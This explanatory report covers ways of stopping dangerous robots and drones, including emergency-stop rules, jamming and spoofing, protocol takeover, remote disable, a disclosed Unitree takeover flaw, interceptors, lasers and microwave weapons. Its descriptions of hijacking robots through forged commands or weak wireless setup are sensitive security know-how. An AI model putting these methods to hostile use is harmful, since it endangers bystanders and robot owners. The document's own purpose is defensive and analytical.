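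Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function that lets a person at a distance receive warnings, stop or start the machine, and move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate while this function is inactive, and it must perform its safety functions by itself even when the supervisor is giving orders. The regulation allows the remote commands only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly. Read literally, this would prevent a supervisor who relies on a camera from stopping the machine remotely when the camera fails, which is just when the supervisor might want to. A maker can avoid the problem by having the machine stop automatically whenever the picture is lost.

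The section on emergency stops does not apply to travelling, which has separate braking requirements, so a bystander cannot count on finding a red button that stops a machine while it is travelling. Under another provision, the machine's moving parts and anything it is holding must not fall if the power or the network fails. A humanoid that collapsed and dropped its load when its battery ran out would seem to break that rule, so its maker would probably need to give it backup power, joints that lock or a way to sit down before the charge is gone.

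### ThreeHalves, a robot with published weak points

Satyress, a Californian start-up, is designing ThreeHalves, a robot whose joints lock when it loses air pressure. It has a humanoid upper body on four legs, and an operator controls it with a joystick for work such as forestry and disaster response. A company representative told The Debrief's *It’s Obviously Quite Over the Top* that it stands just under 7 feet (2.1 metres) tall and weighs 240 pounds (109 kg), about three times as much as Unitree's G1. It has an emergency-stop button on its stomach, air reservoirs in its chest and on its back, and pin locks on all its joints.

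The company publishes instructions for using this feature. Its graphics show a knife and a gun piercing the reservoirs, according to Dezeen's *Satyress designs centaur-like robot to give workers “superpowers” for dangerous jobs*. ChinaTechNews' *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026) adds that the website lists places where the robot has difficulty following someone. The robot slows down considerably in a standard American doorway and cannot turn round in some narrow corridors. Buyers can fit larger horns that keep it from passing through pedestrian doors.

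Satyress mainly argues that nobody can guarantee that software will never cause a control problem, so people need a way to stop the robot that bypasses the software. The locks would provide one, and they may also avoid the fall that follows a power cut in most humanoids. Yanko Design's *A Goat-Headed Robot With a Chainsaw Is Actually a Great Idea* reports that the four-legged base has friction-braked joints and needs no power to stand still. The robot should therefore stay upright on level ground with all its feet down, though it might tip over if the locks engaged mid-step.

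All of this is still a design. Satyress told The Debrief that it was testing components, that the robot did not yet work and that a commercial version was more than two years away. The promotional pictures show the robot holding a petrol chainsaw, and locking the robot's joints would not switch off the saw's separate engine. When machines work together, the EU regulation requires their stop controls to stop related equipment too if leaving it running would be dangerous. Using a knife or pressing the button would bring a person within reach of the saw, and a bullet that misses can hit someone else. A wireless stop in the operator's hand would therefore be safer than any of the published methods.

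Publishing the weak points makes tampering easier. A vandal or thief could immobilise the robot, perhaps while rescuers depend on it. But a locked robot is far less dangerous than one under hostile control, and its joints would at least keep holding up a load. Secrecy would give little protection anyway, since anyone who could examine the robot would find the reservoirs.

The more serious risk comes from someone who wants the robot to keep moving and uses the diagrams to defeat the locks in advance. Vermeer and colleagues call for physical security against people who sabotage safety features. The EU rules require machines to collect evidence of interference with safety-critical software and the electronics that give access to it, but this requirement may not cover a mechanical lock. A test at every start could close much of that gap. The robot would release its air pressure, check that each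 pin had engaged, and stay still if one had not. To be trustworthy, the test would have to run outside the main software, which would add cost. With the test, Satyress could tell bystanders how to stop the robot without having to assume that nobody had tampered with it since the last inspection.

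## Cutting a robot's communications or taking control remotely

A responder who can't get near a robot's stop button may still be able to interfere with its radio signals. Jamming the control link blocks the operator's commands. Disrupting satellite navigation leaves the robot unable to determine its position or makes it calculate a false one. In a protocol takeover, the responder sends commands that the robot accepts as the operator's. Remote disabling uses a channel that the maker or operator already has. In the United States, only certain authorities may jam a drone or take it over, however dangerous it is.

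| Method | What it assumes about the robot | What happens if it works | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming the control link | It needs commands by radio | It follows its lost-link behaviour | Cables, relayed links, onboard autonomy |
| Disturbing satellite navigation | It finds its way by satellite | It drifts, lands, stops or goes the wrong way | Resistant antennas, navigation by camera |
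| Taking over the control protocol | It accepts commands that look genuine | It goes where the responder steers it | Strong authentication, onboard autonomy |
| Remote disable | Its link works and its software obeys | It stops, lands or refuses to start | A lost link, or a hijacker who has closed the channel |

### When the commands stop arriving

A drone's receiver can pick out the operator's signal only if that signal is strong enough compared with the interference. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so at equal power, a jammer's signal from 500 metres away is four times as strong at the drone as an operator's signal from 1,000 metres away. A drone flying away from its operator towards a stadium guarded by a jammer therefore becomes easier to jam as it approaches, but it also has less room to come down safely.

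A jammed drone switches to its lost-link behaviour once its software treats the link as lost. Suppose the software waits two seconds, and jamming starts when the 10 kg drone is 500 metres from the stands and flying towards them at 20 m/s. The drone will be 460 metres away when it switches.

- If it hovers, staff have until its battery runs low to clear the ground below.
- If it lands, it comes down where it is, in an empty car park or on a busy road.
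- If it returns to its launch point, it may take the direct route. A drone that took off on the far side of the stadium and flew round it could cross the stands on its way home.
- If it carries on, it reaches the stands 23 seconds later.

A responder rarely knows how a robot will behave when it loses its link, and the owner may have changed the setting that controls this. A humanoid might kneel or keep moving, and a driverless car that steers itself may not react at all.

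Ukrainian soldiers have had to learn by experience how drones react to jamming. Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) report in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* that some Russian drones fly on when jammed, while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. One unit has used the second reaction to keep drones circling until they ran out of fuel. This works over fields near a front line, but defenders in a city would first need somewhere safe for the drone to fall.

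Whether to jam a drone also depends on the cause of the danger. If the drone is faulty and its operator is trying to land it, jamming cuts off the one person who might succeed. Jamming makes more sense when the operator is the threat.

### Losing or falsifying the robot's position

A drone that loses satellite navigation can usually stay upright using its other sensors, but it may not be able to hold its place. A wind of 5 m/s would carry it 300 metres in a minute. It also can't find its way back to its launch point, so someone who jams both the control link and satellite navigation may disable the lost-link behaviour they were relying on. Spoofing, which means sending counterfeit navigation signals, makes the drone calculate a false position and fly to the wrong place. Jamming or spoofing satellite navigation may hardly affect a humanoid indoors or a car that navigates by camera and laser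 scanner.

Ukraine's record shows how quickly drones' protection against electronic warfare (EW) can improve. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* gives a high point for EW of 45%, apparently from late 2024. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counts hits by Russia's long-range attack drones and accompanying decoys. Hits rose from 90 of 2,629 (3.4%) in January 2025 to 886 of 5,131 (17.3%) in December. Without the decoys, the rate rose from an estimated 5.8% to 28.9%.

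Anokhin attributes part of the increase to 16-element antennas, which can suppress interference by comparing the signals each element receives. But Russia also attacked places closer to the border, steered more drones by live video and launched enough drones to exhaust the defences. The monthly totals therefore do not show how much the antennas contributed.

### Imitating the operator

Of the three hostile radio methods, only a takeover lets the responder choose where the drone goes. The responder's equipment has to recognise the drone's control protocol and send commands that the drone accepts as coming from its operator. Jeffrey Starr, an executive at D-Fend Solutions, told Facilities Dive that authorised staff can land a drone in an area they chose beforehand, whereas a jammed drone may plummet. D-Fend sells takeover technology, so his comparison needs independent support.

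Starr expects takeovers to be a last resort. The same equipment can locate the operator, who is often careless rather than malicious. If the operator is close enough and there is time, an officer can walk over and tell them to land, which is gentler than any interference.

A takeover can also end in a crash. The Ukrainian unit in Laichter and Moroziuk's account found a false command that made Russian drones disconnect from their controllers, and the drones then failed to reconnect and fell to the ground. This worked only for a time. Makers can stop false commands from working by having the robot check cryptographically who sent each one, and they should, because hijackers use the same weakness. As robots become more secure, police will be able to take over fewer of them.

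### Robots that need no radio

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable as it flies. Commands and video travel along the cable as light, so there is no radio link to jam or imitate. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, puts the range of such drones at over 30 km.

Fiber-optic drones have spread fast. In January 2026 they made up no more than 15% of drones along the whole front, according to an officer quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), although Ukraine's forces had received 352,000 since the previous July. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that by September they accounted for 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, so this figure is not directly comparable with the one for the whole front. In November, NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying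 at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) described growing Russian use of a larger cable-guided type that is also hard to detect.

Cables have drawbacks. The spool can weigh more than a kilogram, and another drone crossing the cable can cut it. Euromaidan Press (2025) reports that most systems therefore add a radio backup, which a jammer may be able to block once the cable is lost. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine* reports that the price of good fibre has risen from about $4 to nearly $30 per kilometre, and that some makers have gone back to wireless control. A cable can help police find the operator, because it leads back towards them.

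Relayed radio links are harder to jam than direct ones, but they can still be jammed. In a mesh network, each drone passes signals to others, so commands can take another route if interference blocks one. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, describes Russian footage of a drone striking a Kyiv business centre despite the city's jammers. A second drone, circling nearly 3 km up, relayed the commands and the video.

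A robot with enough onboard autonomy needs no link. *Drone Wars*, an article in the British politician's newsletter The Reset, says that half the drones Ukraine procured in 2025 were meant to have some AI guidance, up from less than 1%. That guidance may range from help in the final approach to control of the whole flight, and the figure describes plans rather than performance. If a humanoid is directed by a language model on a distant server, jamming cuts off new plans, though the robot may finish the movement it has started. The robot can keep planning if the model runs on board.

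Success rates for jamming can overstate how much of an attack it stops. Ukrainian officers claim that a system called Lima neutralises 70% to 95% of radio-controlled drones in its area, according to Fakti's *Ukraine seeks response to new Russian air offensive*, which notes that nobody has independently verified this. Even if the claim is right, it doesn't cover drones that fly by cable or autonomously. If these made up 40% of an attacking group, stopping 90% of the others would stop 54% of the group.

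### Side effects on aircraft, phones and emergency radio

A jammer interferes with every receiver in range that uses the same part of the radio spectrum. According to Starr, jamming can disrupt communication, navigation and transport, among other things. The size of the risk is uncertain because official figures on how often counter-drone jamming has affected aircraft, phones or emergency services are hard to find.

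Interference aimed at one drone can affect aircraft well beyond it, because satellite navigation signals are very weak when they arrive. The satellites are about 20,000 km away, so a transmitter of the same power 1 km away produces a signal about 400 million times stronger, ignoring differences between antennas. Airliners have other ways to navigate, but a small aircraft or a medical helicopter may have fewer. Lima's commander claims that its signals can reach almost 200 km, which would cover about 126,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Greece. A stadium near Newark airport could not accept such a reach, but Ukraine can because it has closed its airspace to civil flights.

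Jamming a robot that uses the mobile network or Wi-Fi also disrupts bystanders' phones, because they use the same channels. People in a crowd might be unable to call an ambulance. If the interference spills into emergency channels, stewards and police could lose contact with each other during an evacuation. Short, directional transmissions reduce these effects but do not eliminate them. If a drone communicates through a SIM card, the phone company can avoid the disruption by blocking that card instead, provided someone can identify it in time.

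### Disabling a robot through its own service

SpaceX cut off Russian drones in this selective way in February 2026. Russian forces had fitted drones with terminals for Starlink, the company's satellite internet service. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes how the terminals let them strike vehicles up to 100 km behind the front with cheap drones that have an average range of 30 km. On 1 February, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX blocked unregistered terminals in the country. A Ukrainian brigade then reported fewer drone operations and ground assaults in its sector.

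The block worked without jamming anyone's phone, but it required distinguishing friendly terminals from enemy ones, so Ukraine had legitimate users register theirs and the rest were disconnected. The Institute for the Study of War expected Russia to need at least half a year to recreate some of the lost effects. Russian forces already had relayed links on some drones, and within eight months they were using those links to steer strikes in Kyiv. The block gave Ukraine a temporary advantage, as electronic countermeasures in this war generally do for the side using them.

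SpaceX cut the drones' link, so what they did next depended on how they were programmed to respond to losing it. A remote disable, by contrast, sends the machine a command to stop. Stopping a moving vehicle this way can be dangerous. A bus that loses power in a tunnel, for example, may trap its passengers. Unless the vehicle is an immediate threat, it is safer to let it finish its journey and then prevent it from restarting.

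In the summer of 2025, the Norwegian public transport operator Ruter tested two electric buses in a disused mine, cut off from mobile networks, to find out who could reach their controls. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Chinese maker Yutong had access to its bus's battery and power controls through a mobile connection, and could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The other bus, an older model from the Dutch maker VDL, had no remote updates, so intruders could not use them to tamper with the bus, but urgent fixes could not be sent that way either.

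Some news outlets overstated the findings. *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (electrive, 2025) corrects a claim that someone in China could remotely control 850 buses in Norway. Access to the power supply does not give control of the steering, and Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever misused its access. In *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* (Sustainable Bus), the company says it makes updates only with the operator's approval and that they don't affect vehicle control. This reply describes Yutong's own policy, while Ruter was testing what the connection makes possible.

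Someone other than Yutong could also have exploited the weakness. Experts found vulnerabilities in a software update platform that Yutong uses, and the platform's provider has since dealt with them. Ruter is adding firewalls to keep control local and a delay so it can inspect updates before they reach a bus. The delay would also hold up an emergency stop sent by the maker, so Ruter would need a separate stop of its own.

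### The same channel in an intruder's hands

A channel that lets an authority stop a robot can also let an intruder control it. On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless setup function of several Unitree robots, including the G1. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, an attacker within short radio range could gain complete control of a robot, which could infect others nearby without human help.

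The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, and said the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Makris was particularly worried that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing an affected model of robot dog. He also warned that an attacker could block software updates, which might leave the maker unable to repair or stop the robot remotely.

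Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and connect the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. This keeps intruders out, but it can remove a way for the maker to intervene. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) found that the G1 sends status reports to servers in China every 300 seconds, and that the service that manages its updates also receives commands. The maker could use such a connection to stop a dangerous robot, but anyone who gained control of the servers could use it too.

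### Restricting wireless reception while keeping a remote stop

Vermeer and colleagues propose banning mobile robots from receiving wireless signals except from authorised sources. They also propose requiring an encrypted wireless connection through which authorised people could direct a robot away from hazards, much as air traffic controllers direct pilots. As written, a robot with a single receiver could satisfy both proposals, because the ban makes an exception for an encrypted channel to a human controller or overseeing authority.

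Another of their proposals, that robots accept software updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station, strengthens the combination. A G1 in constant use has to charge about every two hours, so urgent fixes would reach it quickly, though a robot in storage could miss them for months. Their suggested receivers for keep-away signals around places such as oil refineries are harder to include in the combination, because someone could steal or copy a trusted transmitter.

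Encryption can stop forged commands but not jamming. If a robot keeps operating when it loses its secure channel, a hijacker can block the stop command. If it enters a safe state instead, anyone with a jammer can halt it. For the humanoid in the shopping centre, an unnecessary halt is usually the lesser harm. For a drone carrying urgent medical supplies, finishing the flight might be better.

The remote channel is least dangerous when it can do very little, so its receiver could accept only one command, to enter a safe state, like the receiver of a wireless emergency stop. Suppose a remote channel prevents harm *B* on *n* occasions a year, and intruders use it to cause harm *H* on *m* occasions. The channel is worth having if *nB* > *mH*. Limiting it to a stop command keeps much of *B* and greatly reduces *H*, because an intruder could strand the robot but not drive it into people.

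Stopping a robot is sometimes not enough. A driverless car that has halted on a railway crossing, for example, has to be moved. The car could then accept remote steering, but only at walking pace. At 1.5 m/s, a 2,000 kg car has 2,250 joules of kinetic energy, 1% of what it has at 15 m/s, although it could still crush someone against a wall. Each robot should also have its own key for remote commands, so that a thief who extracts one gains access to only that robot. Anyone with the full list of keys could still stop every robot on it, which is itself dangerous, so the authority should store the list off any network that the robots can reach.

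## Disabling or destroying a robot by physical means

Physical force can stop robots that jamming and remote commands cannot, because it acts on the robot's body, motors or electronics. But the people using it have little control over where the wreckage lands or where a shot goes if it misses.

The table's entries for nets, barriers and guns are rough estimates based on how these methods work. The figures for the other methods come from governments, armed forces and press reports.

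| Method | How it stops the machine | Range | Cost per use | Weather | Groups | Danger to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net | Tangles propellers or limbs | Tens of metres | Low | Wind pushes it off course | One at a time | Drone may fall |
| Barrier | Blocks the way | Only where it stands | Mostly installation | Little effect | Any number on that route | May block escape |
| Gun | Breaks a vital part | Hundreds of metres for small arms | Low for bullets | Fog and darkness hide the target | One at a time | Stray rounds, debris |
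| Interceptor drone | Rams the target or explodes beside it | 25 to 50 km | $3,000 to $5,000 | Cold weakens the battery | One target each | Debris from two aircraft |
| Laser | Burns through a part | Line of sight | About £10 | Fog, rain and dust weaken the beam | One at a time | Falling drone, stray beam |
| Microwaves | Disrupt or damage electronics | Up to 1 km for Britain's weapon | Under 10p of energy | Fog has little effect | Many at once | Falling drones, damaged electronics |

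### How each method works

A net tangles a drone's propellers. If the net is fired from the ground, the drone falls, but a second drone carrying the net can sometimes hold on to its catch and lower it somewhere safe. That makes a drone-carried net one of the gentlest ways to remove a slow, light drone from above a crowd.

To bring down a drone, gunfire has to hit a part it needs to fly, such as a motor or the battery. The Royal Navy (2025) says that the destroyer HMS Diamond successfully used its 30 mm gun against drones launched by Yemen's Houthi rebels. *Ukraine's sky has two kinds of threats now* (Zoria, 2026) reports that mobile gun teams and interceptor drones stop most slow drones in Ukraine. Rounds that miss at sea usually fall into the water, but those fired near a stadium may fall on a street.

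A laser heats a small spot until the material burns or a part fails. The Aviationist's *DragonFire Laser Weapon Engages High Speed Drones in Latest Test* (2025) gives the power of Britain's DragonFire as 50 kilowatts. A three-second burst at that power carries 150,000 joules, though only part of that heats the target. A laser usually works on one target at a time, according to Centrum.cz's *49 dronů, jediný pulz* (2026), which draws on the US congressional auditor GAO. If each drone took four seconds, including re-aiming, 50 drones would take 200 seconds, and drones flying at 20 m/s would cover 4 km in that time.

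A microwave weapon sends out a wider beam that disturbs or damages electronics. CBS News reports that microwaves can damage a drone's components directly, whereas jamming only blocks its communications. Army Technology describes Britain's version as effective against drones that cannot be jammed, which should include fibre-optic drones. Shielded electronics would be harder to disable. Centrum.cz warns that the beam can also affect other equipment in the area, which near a stadium could include phones, cameras and an ambulance's instruments.

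### What the Leonidas demonstration measured

Epirus, a US company, demonstrated its Leonidas microwave weapon at Camp Atterbury, Indiana, on 26 August 2025. It disabled all 61 drones flown against it, according to Epirus (2025). The weapon stopped two groups of three drones coming from opposite directions, then disabled two flying close together, targeting them one at a time. It also dropped a drone into a chosen safety zone and stopped three at different distances simultaneously. Finally, one pulse brought down 49 drones. Axios, the only news outlet present, also reports in *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (2025) that all 49 fell at once.

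Epirus planned the flights, invited the audience and arranged the event for people watching in person. It did not say how far away the drones were. It used the first-generation weapon, designed in 2022, and expects the newer version to have more than double the range.

The demonstration is good evidence that one pulse can stop many drones, but only weak evidence of how often it would. The weapon stopped all 61 drones, but a single pulse brought down 49 of them in the finale, and the company describes only seven separate engagements. A weapon that worked 65% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding seven times in a row.

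The US Army has since tried a prototype based on Leonidas. Scoles's *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms* reports that the prototype brought down 12 out of 12 drones at White Sands Missile Range, New Mexico, in June 2026. This was also a demonstration, held during a visit by the defence secretary.

More useful evidence may come from a pilot programme at US bases. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* that the Pentagon chose Leonidas and three lasers for the programme in October 2026. Military crews will find out how the weapons perform in ordinary use and what they cost to run. The general in charge said there is "no silver bullet" against drones, according to the announcement reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Systems Selected for JIATF 401 Directed-Energy Counter-Drone Pilot Program*.

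### Britain's laser and radio-frequency weapon

The DragonFire laser destroyed its first aerial drones on a military range in the Hebrides, off Scotland, according to the Royal Navy's *Laser downs drones in successful trial of possible future naval weapon* (2024). Later trials used drones with a top speed of 650 km/h, according to Defence Equipment & Support, the defence ministry's procurement body, though the drones may have been flying more slowly when the laser hit them. At 650 km/h a drone covers about 180 metres every second, so a laser that needed four seconds on target would have to stay on the same spot while the drone flew about 720 metres.

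Defence Equipment & Support also says that DragonFire can hit a £1 coin from a kilometre away, and that a shot costs £10, compared with hundreds of thousands of pounds for a missile. Hitting a coin on a range does not show how often the weapon would hit a target that is weaving or flying through fog. The £10 also excludes the price of the weapon. The government has signed a £316 million contract to develop DragonFire further and install it on a destroyer by 2027. If the navy fired 10,000 shots with the equipment supplied under that contract, the contract alone would add £31,600 to the cost of each shot, which is still less than the cost of a missile.

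Britain's radio-frequency weapon works on the same principle as Leonidas. Soldiers tested it in West Wales. Defence Equipment & Support's *British Army test radiofrequency weapon on drones for the first time* gives a range of up to 1 km and an energy cost of under 10p a shot. Rozouvan's *UK radio frequency directed energy weapon downs first UAV swarm in test* reports that it brought down two swarms in a single engagement and more than 100 drones in all the trials combined. Army Technology describes one swarm of up to 100 drones, which seems to merge the swarm engagement with the total for all the trials.

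If the weapon could hit targets 1 km away, its crew would have 50 seconds against the stadium drone, but less than six against one flying at 650 km/h. The weapon is a demonstrator, and its success on a closed military range does not show how well it would work in battle or near a city.

### Ukraine's interceptor drones in combat

Ukraine's interceptor drones have a long record against an enemy who adapts, which these directed-energy weapons largely lack. Radar or acoustic sensors detect an approaching drone, and a pilot then flies the interceptor towards it, usually by hand, and rams it or sets off a charge beside it. The Sting, a common type, reportedly exceeds 300 km/h and has a range of about 25 km.

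Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) gives two different success rates for interceptor drones. President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed an average of over 60% in late 2025. In February 2026, by the commander-in-chief's figures, interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed more than 1,500 drones, or roughly 24 for every 100 sorties. Both figures may be right if Zelensky's excludes flights on which the pilot never found a target. The lower figure is the better one for deciding how many interceptors to buy.

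Even at that rate, interceptors are cheap. They cost $3,000 to $5,000 each, so a kill cost at most about $21,000 if every sortie used up an interceptor. A Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers, costs at least $35,000 to make, and one Patriot missile costs over $3 million. The comparison is less favourable when the target is one of the foam and plywood decoys that make up about a third of Russia's mass attacks.

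Interceptor drones made one in three of Ukraine's drone kills in February, according to an air force spokesman quoted in UNN's *Ukrainian interceptors destroy every third enemy drone*. Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed interception rate by interceptor drones doubles over past four months* (2026) quotes the defence minister on their growing success up to May. *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) reports that guns, missiles, aircraft and electronic warfare also contributed, and that the overall interception rate rose from 80.2% in December 2025 to 90% in March.

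Russia then introduced large numbers of jet-powered Shaheds, which many interceptors could not catch. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, count about 350 jet launches in June and 1,500 in July, and find that the share of all drones intercepted fell. In October, Ukraine shot down 4,859 of 6,473 Shaheds, a total also given in the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). It shot down 89% of conventional Shaheds and 66% of jets, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). Those percentages imply that roughly 1,300 jets and 280 conventional Shaheds got past the defences.

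The defence then improved. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reports that Ukraine shot down 77.4% of jet-powered drones and 91% of other drones in the week of 22 to 28 November. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, calculates that 255 jet-powered drones and about 70 others escaped that week.

All these totals come from one side in a war. Some hits are supported by more than a commander's word. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026), units record them on video and a separate state body, Brave1, verifies them. That should limit false claims, but a success rate also requires an accurate count of failed attempts. A drone that escapes does not necessarily reach its target. On the night of 2 November, 39 of 193 attack drones got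 through, and officials recorded strikes at 26 places.

An interceptor's speed makes it attractive for a civilian site. A Sting already flying at 300 km/h from the stadium towards the 10 kg drone would close a 700-metre gap in about seven seconds and meet the drone some 560 metres from the stands. But the interceptor needs good radar, a trained pilot and empty ground underneath. Ukrainian crews also contend with jamming, freezing batteries, fatigue on night shifts and infrared lamps that Russian drones carry to blind the pilots' cameras.

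### Fifty drones and a second attempt

If *n* drones attack and each attempt stops a drone with probability *s*, the average number left after *k* attempts at each is

*n*(1 − *s*)*ᵏ*

provided that failures are independent. With 50 drones and a success rate of 90%, an average of 5 remain after one attempt each and 0.5 after two. An average of 0.5 is less reassuring than it sounds. The chance that at least one drone gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

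Failures often have a shared cause, which makes a second attempt much less useful. Suppose a laser stops every drone on nine days out of ten and none on the tenth because of fog. Its success rate is still 90% per attempt, and the average number of drones left after one attempt is still 5. The average stays at 5 after a second attempt, because the fog blocks that shot too.

Jet-powered Shaheds outran Ukraine's interceptors, and sending more of the same type would not have helped because they were no faster. More interceptors would have helped against a conventional Shahed that escaped through a pilot's mistake, but stopping the jets required faster interceptors or other weapons. Extra interceptors also don't help if a faulty radar sends them all to the wrong place.

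A second attempt to stop a robot helps most when it works differently from the first. Guns might work when light fog weakens a laser, for instance, but both could fail if they relied on the same camera. Time also limits further attempts, since a crew that needs 30 seconds to prepare another shot cannot fire again at a drone that will arrive in 20.

### How hard a falling drone hits

At a height *h* of 100 metres, the 10 kg drone has a potential energy of

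*mgh* = 10 × 9.8 × 100 = 9,800 joules

Without air resistance, the drone would hit the ground at 44 m/s, or about 160 km/h. Air resistance slows a wide, light machine considerably. If the drone's drag area (frontal area multiplied by a factor for shape) were 0.25 square metres, it would land at about 25 m/s with roughly 3,100 joules of energy, still more than 40 times that of the 35 kg humanoid at walking pace. By then it would be near its top falling speed, so a fall from 200 metres would add little to the impact energy.

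The number of people endangered by a falling drone depends mostly on how crowded the ground below is. A wreck that strikes an area of 1 square metre would hit two people on average in stands with two people per square metre. In a car park with one person per 500 square metres, the average would be 0.002, a thousand times lower. An explosive charge that breaks the drone into pieces spreads the energy over a wider area, which can turn one serious injury into several lesser ones or simply hit more people.

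### The Battle of Palmdale

On 16 August 1956, the US Navy launched an unmanned Grumman Hellcat, an old propeller-driven fighter, from Point Mugu on the Californian coast as a target for a missile test over the Pacific. Soon after take-off at 11:34 am, it stopped responding to radio commands and turned towards Los Angeles. The transmitter on the ground or the receiver in the aircraft may have failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’*.

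The Navy asked the Air Force for help, and two F-89D Scorpion jets took off from a nearby base. Each carried 104 unguided Mighty Mouse rockets and no cannon. The Air Force intended to fire these rockets in large numbers at formations of Soviet bombers. The jets caught up with the drone at 30,000 feet (about 9,100 metres) and followed it across Los Angeles while the crews waited for it to reach a less populated area.

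When the crews tried to attack, the rockets did not fire. The crews had chosen the automatic system's mode for attacking in a turn because the Hellcat kept turning, and that mode had a design fault. The drone then headed back towards Los Angeles. The crews switched to manual fire, but the jets no longer had gun sights. The X-Hunters, a team of crash-site researchers, explain that the Air Force had removed the sights a month earlier because the automatic system was supposed to make them unnecessary.

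The two jets fired all 208 of their rockets at the drone without bringing it down. Each missed with 42 near Castaic and 32 near Newhall, then fired its last 30 as the drone flew towards the town of Palmdale.

The rockets started three large fires and many smaller ones. The U.S. Naval Institute's *The Battle of Palmdale* lists 150 acres burned near Castaic, 100 in Placerita Canyon and 350 in Soledad Canyon, about 240 hectares in all. The Placerita fire ignited oil sumps and came within 100 yards (91 metres) of an explosives plant. It took 500 firefighters two days to bring the fires under control.

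Edna Carlson was at home in Palmdale with her six-year-old son when a piece of shrapnel came through her front window, bounced off the ceiling, went through a wall and ended up in a kitchen cupboard. Another fragment narrowly missed a visitor on a couch in a nearby house. A rocket exploded in front of a car driven by 17-year-old Larry Kempton, shredding a tyre and making 17 holes in the radiator, bonnet and windscreen. Bomb-disposal teams had to collect unexploded rockets, which should have disarmed themselves as they slowed down. The rockets injured nobody.

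The Hellcat ran out of fuel, cut three power lines and crashed in empty desert eight miles (13 km) east of Palmdale's airport. The attempt to stop it caused all the damage in the town and the canyons. Peter Merlin, the historian who found the crash site, defends the decision to fire because the drone might have fallen on a house in Los Angeles. That risk justifies firing over open country with a weapon likely to work, but it is a much weaker defence of the last salvo, which the crews fired towards a town after 148 rockets had missed.

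### When to hold fire

The decision to shoot depends, like any response to a doubtful threat, on the probability *p* of harm and its size *L*, here the number of people hurt. It also depends on the probability *s* that shooting prevents that harm, and on the average number *D* of people whom the debris and stray shots would hurt. Shooting is worthwhile only if

*psL* > *D*

Suppose a camera drone hovering over the stands has a 1% chance of failing and falling on two people. Even if shooting it had a 90% chance of preventing the harm (*s*), it would prevent an average of only 0.018 injuries, while the falling wreck would cause about two. Finding the operator and clearing the seats underneath would be far better. If there were a 50% chance that the drone carried a bomb able to hurt 100 people, shooting it could prevent an average of 45 injuries, with the wreck still causing about two. But *s*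 would be much lower if the bomb exploded when the drone hit the ground, so the drone would have to be shot before it reached the crowd.

Waiting is usually right when a drone is over empty ground and its battery or fuel will run out before it can reach people. Moving people works best when the machine is stationary or slow. A stadium takes minutes to empty, and a rush for the exits can crush people, so with 50 seconds left, staff would do better to move spectators under the nearest solid roof.

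Uncertainty about the target is another reason to wait before firing, even with a laser, which leaves no rockets behind. In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection fired a laser near Fort Bliss, Texas, at what officials took for a threatening drone. Scoles reports that it may have been a party balloon. Nobody had coordinated the shot with the FAA, which closed the airspace around El Paso's airport. Two weeks later, the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone that turned out to belong to Customs and Border Protection. The FAA later concluded from a joint test that the laser system posed minimal risk to air traffic, but that does not make it easier for a crew to identify a target.

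### Doors, stairs and barriers against ground robots

People can often stop a ground robot without breaking it, because walls and kerbs limit where it can go. The evidence is strongest for fixed barriers against vehicles. ASTM F2656, a US crash-test standard, has a rating for barriers that stop a truck of about 6,800 kg at 80 km/h. At that speed the truck has roughly 1.7 million joules of kinetic energy, more than seven times as much as a 2,000 kg driverless car at 15 m/s. Results from these crash tests apply directly to driverless cars, because the physics of the crash is the same whether a person or a computer is driving, but they do not apply to plastic barriers or a line of parked bicycles.

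A driverless car with working software will usually brake for an obstacle, even one too flimsy to stop it by force. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. These methods depend on the car's sensors and software, so they might not work on a car that has been hijacked or whose sensors have failed.

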